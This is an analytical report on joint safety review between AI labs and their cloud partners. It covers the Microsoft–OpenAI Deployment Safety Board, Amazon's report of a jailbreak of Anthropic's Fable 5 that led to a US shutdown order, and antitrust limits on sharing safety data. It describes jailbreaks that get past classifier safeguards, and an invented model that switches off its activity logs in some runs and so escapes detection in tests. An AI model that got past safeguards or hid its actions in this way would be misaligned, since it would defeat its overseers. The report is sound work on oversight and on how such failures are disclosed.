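Both companies wanted the models released. Microsoft hoped that a chatbot would help Bing compete with Google, and OpenAI got much of the computing power and money it needed from Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in 2023, the year of the Bing launch. OpenAI's representatives would have found it hard to delay their largest funder's most important new product.

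Microsoft and OpenAI did not have identical interests, however. OpenAI stood to suffer if Microsoft embarrassed itself with an OpenAI model, so it had reason to speak up about Bing. Microsoft had the same reason to worry about a careless release by OpenAI. A joint review can make use of these concerns, but it works best on risks that would hurt the company that isn't releasing the product. It gives much less protection when both companies would profit from a release and the harm would fall on other people.

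The DSB also connected the companies through the teams that build and launch products. Those teams understood the models better than a board of directors would. But if a team skipped a step, the people above it might not hear about it. In the India breach, the team responsible would have been among the first to know and would have had the least reason to report it.

The companies could have fixed this easily by sending a named director on each side a one-page notice of every decision and every known breach. Directors already receive more material than they can read, so some would have ignored the notices, but Toner, who asked for the documents, would probably have read them.

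As far as anyone has reported, no regulator, auditor or other outsider received the DSB's decisions, so the dispute in June 2024 came down to Kokotajlo's and Shaw's conflicting accounts. A list of review dates and outcomes could have settled it quickly. There is a good case for keeping the artefacts private, because engineers write more frankly about a model's failures if they don't expect competitors or opposing lawyers to read them, but it doesn't justify hiding the date of an approval.

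### The case for the DSB

Microsoft and OpenAI deserve some credit for creating the DSB. They agreed in advance on which models were powerful enough to need a review, and they put safety staff from both companies into a single process. They did this in 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI and the company could have given Microsoft its models with only a technical manual.

The DSB also seems to have withheld approval, at least temporarily. If Toner's information was right, it had approved only one of the three GPT-4 features that Altman listed. Claiming an exemption from the DSB would also have had little point if its review had been a pure formality. Kokotajlo, however, recalled that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

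The agreement to review releases jointly was useful even though Microsoft skipped the review for the India test, because it allowed employees to call the test a breach. Without the DSB, the test would have been an ordinary product experiment, and the employee who stopped McCauley might have had nothing to report. The DSB's methods also improved, according to Toner's account as reported by Lopatto.

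A partner takes on a risk by joining a joint safety board, since it can't easily claim afterwards that it knew nothing. One lawsuit already alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

### After the October 2025 restructuring

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, and neither company appears to have announced whether the Deployment Safety Board survived the change. The board may still meet, or it may have lapsed without a formal decision.

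Joint review is still needed. In September 2026 Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models, according to *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft also sells Anthropic's Claude, which a joint body with OpenAI would have no reason to review.

The reviews visible today are each run by a single company. OpenAI has the SSC, and Microsoft has a Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which AI companies publish accounts of their safety practices. Microsoft uses its framework to check whether a model could give significant help to someone building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carrying out a highly destructive cyberattack, and whether it can complete expert-level tasks by itself,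 including AI research. A model with low or medium risk can go ahead with suitable safeguards, while one with high or critical risk first needs further review and stronger measures. Microsoft also continued its own pre-release reviews and adversarial testing through 2024, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

Separate reviews have the advantage that neither company has to bargain with the other over the result, but each review may be based on only part of the evidence. The SSC has OpenAI's test results, and Microsoft has the results from its own products. The joint process was supposed to bring both sets of results to the same people.

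Microsoft now favors much broader review than a closed committee of two companies. Its December 2026 policy paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, calls for combining companies' own evaluations with assessment by qualified third parties and government testing. For the most advanced models, the government tests would be compulsory before release. Outside testing would also suit Microsoft commercially, because it sells other developers' models and would depend less on what those developers choose to disclose.

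### A joint review in the invented example

Suppose the lab and partner in the invented example have a joint review body with three members from each company. The new model is good enough at office work to pass an agreed threshold, so neither company may release it without the body's approval. The lab's managers prepare the papers for the review and again report only the exam-style runs, which had one failure in 200.

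One of the partner's members is a safety engineer. Unlike a board observer, she can question the testers and run the model herself, so she decides to repeat the test with 100 tasks. If she copies the exam style and the model fails at the 0.5% rate in the papers, she has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures (0.995^100). If she uses untidy tasks like the lab's, where the model failed 14 times in 200, that chance is below one in a thousand. Choosing the right kind of task matters far more than using a large number of them, and she can't tell from the papers which kind to choose.

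Meanwhile, the partner's product team has an early copy of the model and has quietly switched it on for a few customers in one country. The customers give it 1,000 tasks. If these tasks resemble the untidy runs, the model will switch off its activity records in about 70 of them. Some customers complain to the support desk.

The product team now has the strongest evidence in either company. Sharing it would mean admitting that the team skipped the review, so the team decides to investigate first. The safety engineer, who works in another building at the same company, doesn't hear about the evidence.

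The two companies could have planned for this by promising not to discipline anyone who reported an unreviewed test within two days, and by having the support desk copy complaints about unreleased models to the joint body. The engineer would then have seen the complaints three weeks before the release. She would have known to try untidy tasks, and she could have asked the lab's testers directly whether they had seen anything similar.

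The body compares the two sets of results and approves the model on the condition that it has no permission to change settings on customers' computers until the testers can explain the failures. At a board meeting, the lab's chief executive tells the directors that the body has approved the release, but leaves out the condition. If the body sends its decision only to the managers, the directors have no reason to doubt him. If it also sends the decision to a named director at each company, the lab's named director can ask him at that meeting whether the engineers have removed the permission.

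## When a partner finds a problem itself: Amazon and Anthropic's Fable 5

A partner that runs a lab's model on its own computers can test the model and hear customers' complaints about it, and the lab may see none of this. Amazon, for instance, has long told customers of Bedrock, its service for selling other companies' models, that the developers of those models can't read customers' prompts or the models' answers.

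In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about it, and by the following night Anthropic had taken the model offline on the government's orders. Anthropic has published an account of what happened. Officials and people close to both companies have described it to journalists, mostly anonymously, and Amazon has said almost nothing.

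### What Anthropic had released

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos models only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first twelve organisations to join.

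Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch.

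Anthropic told the government several times when it planned to release Fable, and a source close to the company said that officials did not object. The Commerce Department's tests had raised no significant concerns, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Relations were nevertheless poor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had recently threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign telecoms company they linked to China had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. When Amazon's warning arrived, the government was therefore already considering the measure it later took.

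### From release to withdrawal, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's testing team, announced that his colleagues had developed a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) within a few hours of getting access.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release, but no published account gives the exact date of their finding. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy raised it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, described the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other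 labs.

That night Amazon gave officials a written report. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What they said is not publicly known.

On Friday 12 June Bessent met other senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. At around noon they asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and they had him on the phone by about 1:15pm. What happened next is disputed. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration spent hours "begging them" to work with it (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without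 giving any details of the threat.

Amodei spoke to officials three times. He argued that the bypass was specific and less serious than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the models, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, later wrote that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the conversations replied that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because officials who wanted the models down that afternoon would have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

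At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. When Amodei phoned to say that the order would in effect take the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). By about 10pm users had lost access to Fable.

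### An order without published reasons

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

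The letter cited two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions whether these powers cover the order. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

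The secrecy had safety as well as legal consequences. Because the letter contained no specifics about the danger, Anthropic had to work out which finding had alarmed the government before it could test or fix anything.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Anthropic offered changes to its safeguards. The NSA and CAISI, the government's AI testing body, said the changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

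Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get it back.

### Did Amazon tell Anthropic?

Amazon probably told Anthropic about the problem, but neither company has said when or how. Herrera and Nolan reported on 18 June that Amazon "promptly notified" the lab before Jassy called the White House. They did not give a date for the notice, name who sent or received it, or say whether it went through an engineer, an account manager or a reporting form. Three days earlier, their colleague Kahn (2026) had written in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

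In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report "that we believe is the basis" of the order. So it had a copy by then, although it did not say who had provided it. In its longer account of 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon but did not say when it first saw the report.

Fable came out on a Tuesday, and Jassy spoke to officials that Thursday. Anthropic therefore had at most about two days' notice before the government knew, and may have had none. Nobody has reported Amazon telling Anthropic that Jassy had raised the matter with Bessent.

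The statement of 12 June also said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to Anthropic had produced harmless answers or minor findings. If Amazon's report was one of those disclosures, someone at Anthropic received the warning and judged it unimportant, perhaps correctly. In that case the failure came afterwards, because Amazon's chief executive was describing the finding to the Treasury Secretary while Anthropic regarded it as minor.

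### How serious was the finding?

Amazon has not published its report. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that Fable had identified minor flaws, not that it had written exploit code.

Officials thought the bypass unlocked a dangerous capability. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, so a gap in the safeguards around it was worse than the same gap in another company's model. A White House official said the NSA had checked Amazon's findings and the administration felt it had "proof". The *New York Times* heard that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. The agency may have checked the findings without being asked what to do about them.

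Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could test most of the models it named. Several officials told the *Times* that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's leading model had the same capabilities.

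Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote in a post quoted in Ma's *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (2026). She considered the research defensive because the model had given the kind of help people need to repair their own software. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* paraphrased her as saying that the researchers had bypassed Fable's guardrails, but her own posts are better evidence of her view. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Most of them had presumably not seen the report.

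Both sides were partly right. The safeguards failed to block behaviour that Anthropic had set them to block, but that behaviour was in the safety margin, where Anthropic expected most requests to be harmless. It remains unclear whether someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and no published evidence contradicts this. But Anthropic didn't release its detailed comparison with other models until 30 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials had to weigh Amazon's report against Amodei's assurances.

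Who reported the problem may have mattered as much as the problem itself. Davies had announced on launch day that his team's jailbreak produced malicious answers, and that two more days of work had extended it to some tasks with several malicious steps. In *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), SiliconANGLE at first suspected that this work had prompted the order. Davies's jailbreak seemed more worrying than Amazon's finding, yet the reported accounts of the White House meetings are about Amazon.

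### Why Amazon went to the government

Amazon has said publicly that, as a large cloud provider, it often hears from governments that "seek our counsel on potential security risks", but it would not discuss the details. A person familiar with its discussions told POLITICO that Amazon was answering a request for feedback on Fable. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy brought up the finding himself. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked Amazon a general question earlier in the week. Nolan (2026) points out in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that it is also unclear whether Amazon ran the tests because the government asked.

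The evidence therefore most directly supports duty as Amazon's motive, in the loose sense of answering a government customer honestly. Amazon may also have worried about its exposure as a host. If hackers had misused Fable through its cloud a month later, officials would have asked why Amazon had kept quiet. But hosting Fable also gave Amazon a reason to be cautious about speaking up, because its cloud business lost access to the models along with everyone else, as a spokesperson confirmed to the Miami Herald.

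The evidence for urgency is mixed. Jassy raised the problem within two days of the release, while anyone could use the model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject. But Jassy brought up the problem on a call about another topic, and an executive who believed an attack was imminent would probably not have waited for that call.

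Nothing published shows that Amazon doubted Anthropic's response. Officials complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, but they meant its reaction to them on the Friday, after Jassy had spoken to Bessent.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic counts against rivalry as its motive, although outsiders suspect rivalry most readily because Amazon sells its own models and owns part of OpenAI. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to add as much as $20 billion, GeekWire reported, and Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. The order came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares. Jassy also told Bessent that other labs' models worried him, which suggests he was not trying to hurt Anthropic in particular.

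Amazon's shares carry no votes, but this probably made little difference, because even a voting shareholder could not have forced Anthropic to change a model between Tuesday and Thursday. Jassy could have called Amodei, but nobody has reported whether he did. He may not have expected such a drastic reaction from the government, although he must have known how bad its relationship with Anthropic was.

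### Reporting routes before and after June

Vulnerability disclosure policies are a well-established way for software companies to receive warnings from outsiders. In such a policy, a company explains where to report a flaw and usually promises not to sue people who follow the rules. The finder customarily tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling anyone else. Google's security researchers, for example, normally allow 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

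AI labs have adopted this system, but it doesn't fully suit jailbreaks. Engineers can usually fix a faulty line of code, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the company has to decide which ones matter. Since 2024 it had offered rewards mainly for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and Amazon's narrow finding probably would not have qualified.

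A partner is more likely to report a problem through its own contacts at the lab than through a public form, although no known clause in Amazon's contracts specifies whom to contact.

When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks on HackerOne, a service that collects reports from security researchers. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, it is drafting a shared severity scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to Amazon's finding, as far as the public accounts allow.

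| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with existing tools | Low, because weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | Low according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | Unclear: the technique was simple, but it mostly produced help with routine defensive work |
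| Discoverability | Others can easily obtain the technique | High once the press had described it |

Anthropic's June description did not explain how to combine the scores. Amazon's finding might rate as moderate if users add the scores up, but it is trivial if a low capability gain overrides everything else. Amazon and Anthropic could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether the finding needs an urgent response.

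Even so, a shared scale would have helped on 12 June, because officials and Amodei could have argued about the score instead of whether to call the finding a jailbreak. Anthropic says that for the most severe cases, it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to join the vulnerability-reporting clearinghouse that the president had ordered on 2 June. This should let officials hear the lab's assessment along with the partner's. Anthropic did not promise to tell the companies that host its models about jailbreaks that others find. It also published no agreement that a partner will contact the lab before or at the same time as the government.

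A partner should stay free to go to the authorities, particularly if a lab ignores its concerns. But labs might respond to the events of June 2026 by sharing less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, Ma reported. Labs could also give partners later access to new models, to leave them less time to find problems before launch.

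### The invented example in reverse

Suppose the lab in the invented example tested its model only on exam-style tasks, saw one failure in 200, and released the model on time. Two weeks later, three of the partner's customers complained about gaps in their activity records. A support manager noticed that all three used the new model and told the partner's safety engineer. She ran 200 untidy tasks, and in 14 of them the model switched off the program that records its actions.

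She can protect the partner's customers that afternoon by removing the model's permission to change the setting. The lab's direct customers and those of other cloud companies are still exposed, so the lab needs to know.

Her usual contact at the lab deals with prices and computing capacity. The lab's public form is for reporting jailbreaks, but nobody was trying to get past a safeguard. The fault would score close to zero for capability gain on a scale like Anthropic's draft, because it gives an attacker nothing. She fills in the form anyway, and the lab puts her report in the queue for the following week.

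The partner has promised its customers not to share their files, so it sends the lab a summary without transcripts. A tester at the lab tries 50 of the usual exam-style tasks. If the model fails at the old rate of 0.5%, he has a 78% chance of seeing no failures (0.995^50). He sees none and closes the report as "could not reproduce". With 50 untidy tasks and a failure rate of 7%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been under 3%.

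Meanwhile, the partner's chief executive has read the engineer's one-page summary. On a call with an official about electricity for data centres, he mentions that the lab's new model sometimes hides what it has done. That evening, the official phones the lab's chief executive and asks what he is doing about it. The lab's chief executive has never heard of the problem, and his staff can find only the closed report.

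The engineer could have prevented this by writing 50 messy tasks with made-up data and sending them, with her summary, to both the lab's head of safety and her own chief executive. The lab's tester could have run them overnight, and the official would have received a failure rate and a date for the fix.

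## Competition law: which exchanges between rivals are risky

Microsoft, Amazon and Google partner with AI labs but also build their own AI models, so a partner's engineer who reports a fault to a lab is often writing to a competitor. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may tell each other and can bar one person from helping to run two competing companies.

The same fact can be both a safety warning and a commercial secret. If a lab tells its partner that a new model completes 80% of a set of expert hacking tasks, the partner learns that the model needs strong safeguards, and also how advanced its rival's technology is. If the lab shares a release date in advance, the partner can use the time to test the model or to bring forward the launch of its own. An explanation of why a model misbehaves can also reveal how the lab trained it.

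A lab can rely on trade secret law to keep such facts to itself, but competition law can limit sharing even when both companies want it. The concern is that rivals who know each other's plans will compete less, leaving customers to pay more or wait longer for better products.

### Serving two competitors at once

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The ban applies without proof that the arrangement did any harm. Courts have said that it removes the opportunity for rivals to coordinate their decisions or exchange sensitive information.

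The ban covers companies whose capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, their net worth) each exceed $54,402,000, the figure that the FTC announced for 2026. It does not apply if the companies barely compete, which means that one of these is true:

- Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200.
- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

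The percentages help very large companies. A partner with total sales of $500 billion could have almost $10 billion of sales in competition with a lab and still qualify for the 2% exception. If a director was eligible when elected and a later change creates a conflict, such as the partner launching a rival model, the director can stay on for up to a year.

### What the agencies said about observers

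Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft included a claim under Section 8. He pointed to Reid Hoffman's years on both companies' boards and to Dee Templeton's months as Microsoft's observer. The defendants replied that the claim was moot because both had left.

On 10 January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on whether anyone had broken the law, but they told the judge how they interpret it. In their view, a company can violate Section 8 by choosing an agent to sit on a competitor's board, even if it calls that agent an observer. They wrote that an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", depending on the facts.

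They also argued that a claim can survive the resignation of a company's representative. If the company used the seat to obtain sensitive information, it may still have that information afterward, and this may harm competition for as long as the information stays sensitive.

The filing was an argument to a judge and did not change the law, but its position seems likely to outlast the administration that wrote it. Cadwalader, a law firm, says the FTC was unanimous in its view on observers. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, supported the filing with one reservation. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that he would have left out an argument based on the FTC's broader power over unfair competition, a power the agency has used against overlaps that Section 8 does not cover.

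The Justice Department had recently shown concern about board observers. In December 2024, under pressure from the department, the Chinese company Tencent removed two directors from the board of the games company Epic and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there.

A partner's observer who hears about prices and launch plans, as well as any safety information, therefore exposes the partner to legal risk. The lab's testers could avoid the Section 8 problem by briefing the partner's safety engineers directly, since neither group sits on a board. They would still have to consider the law on agreements between competitors.

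### When an exchange of information breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's effects on competition in the relevant market. A court can infer an agreement from the companies' conduct, even if they signed nothing.

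An agreement between rivals to exchange information can itself be illegal. In *Container* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers who told each other their latest prices on request. They had not agreed what to charge, but the exchange had kept prices from falling further. In *Gypsum* (1978), the Court added that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can improve it. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court examined salary surveys that oil companies shared. It considered how recent and specific the data were, whether the public could see them, and whether coordination would be easy in that market.

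By those measures, AI test results look sensitive, because few companies make frontier models and the results are recent, specific and secret. But a court would also ask how the exchange affected competition. In the invented example, the model switches off its activity records in 14 of 200 untidy runs. That figure doesn't help a rival raise its prices. Learning that the lab will launch three months late might help it do so, because the rival would have less reason to hurry or offer discounts.

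A lab and its partner are also supplier and distributor, and a distributor needs to know about faults in what it sells. Courts normally judge agreements between suppliers and distributors under the rule of reason. Sharing information about faults becomes harder to defend if it reaches the people who build the partner's own models.

A partner that sells several labs' models could also be accused of organising collusion between them. In their 2025 filing, the agencies noted that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although it did not compete with them. If Microsoft told OpenAI and Anthropic about each other's launch plans, and both adjusted their dates, Microsoft could face a similar accusation.

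A safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the law does not let companies decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

No court appears to have ruled on an exchange of AI safety information. The table applies the general rules to some likely cases.

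| Exchange | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lab tells a partner how to reproduce a fault in the model the partner sells | Plainly lawful | The distributor needs it to protect customers |
| A partner reports a jailbreak to the lab that made the model | Plainly lawful | It concerns the lab's own product |
| Several companies share known attack prompts | Plainly lawful, if they share nothing else | The prompts say little about prices or plans |
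| A lab gives a partner full test results for an unreleased model | Doubtful | The results also show the model's commercial strengths |
| A lab gives a partner its release date | Doubtful | The partner needs time to prepare, but could also time its own launch |
| A partner passes one lab's unpublished results to another lab | Doubtful, and risky if they reveal plans | The partner becomes a link between competitors |
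| Rivals tell each other their future prices | Risky | Each can charge more if it knows what the others will do |
| Rivals agree to hold back their models for three months | Risky | They are limiting what customers can buy |

The safest practice is for companies to share the fact and decide separately how to respond. A partner that hears of the 14 failures can postpone its own product, but it takes a much greater risk if it promises the lab that neither company will launch until both are satisfied.

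### The British test of "material influence"

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA examined whether Microsoft had gained so much power over OpenAI that their partnership counted as a merger.

British law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect the company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market. The next is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next if the companies are large enough in the UK. It considers votes, board seats and whether a lab depends on the other company for money, computing power or sales.

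On 5 March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but did not have de facto control (*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). OpenAI had found other investors and begun to buy computing power elsewhere. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, and it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. According to the law firm Weil, it accepted in a separate case that Microsoft had no material influence over the French lab Mistral.

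According to the decision, Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it the right to appoint a director of the nonprofit, but Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement left it out. Microsoft could therefore have had an appointee on the board during part of Hoffman's time there, but Hoffman was not one.

The British test gives a partner some reason to ask for safety information instead of a veto over releases. A veto might let the partner change the lab's strategy, whereas reading the lab's test results does not. If the partner already had a high degree of influence, a veto could help turn that influence into control.

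### Safeguards, and what they do to a warning

Companies have several ways to exchange sensitive information without breaking competition law. Most come from mergers and industry surveys, where a delay of a few weeks rarely does harm.

A clean team is a small group that sees the other company's secrets and passes on only what its colleagues need. Its members may be outside consultants, or employees with no role in competing products. At a partner, the clean team could read the lab's transcripts and tell the product managers only that the model must not have permission to change settings. The arrangement suits safety work well because the people who judge the evidence see all of it. Members are hard to find, because few engineers understand a model's failures and the partner may want the same people to work on its own models.

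Delay and aggregation make data less useful to competitors. US agencies used to accept surveys of prices and wages in health care if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none contributing more than a quarter. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, but lawyers still know it well. Delay or aggregation can, however, make a safety warning useless. A lab that launches in four weeks can't wait three months, and an average across five labs would not show a partner which model to keep out of its products. Even combining results within one lab would hide the difference between 1 failure in 200 exam-style runs and 14 in 200 untidy runs, because the combined figure would be 15 in 400.

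A neutral intermediary collects information from each company, removes what the others don't need, and passes on the rest. It can act quickly if it has technical staff and the companies have agreed in advance what it may send. Exchanges through an intermediary can still be unlawful, because competitors can reach an illegal agreement through a third party.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

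The AI industry already has an intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, so its members include the two labs and three partners that matter most here.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

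- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously

The fault in the invented example might fit the third category. Skipped reviews and employees' doubts about a launch don't clearly fit any of the categories.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A partner that learned of a fault this way could use the information to protect its products, a use that the standard venture capital contract does not clearly allow. It could also fix the same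 fault in its own models, so a lab that shares a warning may be helping a competitor.

The Frontier Model Forum has published some evidence that members use the agreement. In February 2026, its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to improve their models. The forum also drew on the exchange to write guidance on questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes in biology and computer security. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the forum to detect distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

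These accounts don't show how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they arrived, or whether any delayed a release. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement before Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A jailbreak is the forum's first example of a vulnerability, but neither company has said whether Amazon reported this one through the forum.

### The case for a safe harbour

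A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a detailed case for one. The article was written by advocates, whose institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, but the obstacle it describes is plausible. When a researcher finds a flaw and wants to phone someone at another lab that day, lawyers at the researcher's company can't approve the call without studying the facts, and busy researchers may not bother to ask.

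Lawyers also have less official guidance than before. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that they are now working on an update. A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, told Congress in June 2026 that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. In his written statement (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share.

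Computer security offers a precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, which the agencies don't control, and in 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such exchanges. Congress extended that law in February 2026, but only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

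In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers six kinds of risk, including a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off. The bill would let companies share information and help each other in good faith, and coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted only to reduce a covered risk. Senators then tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

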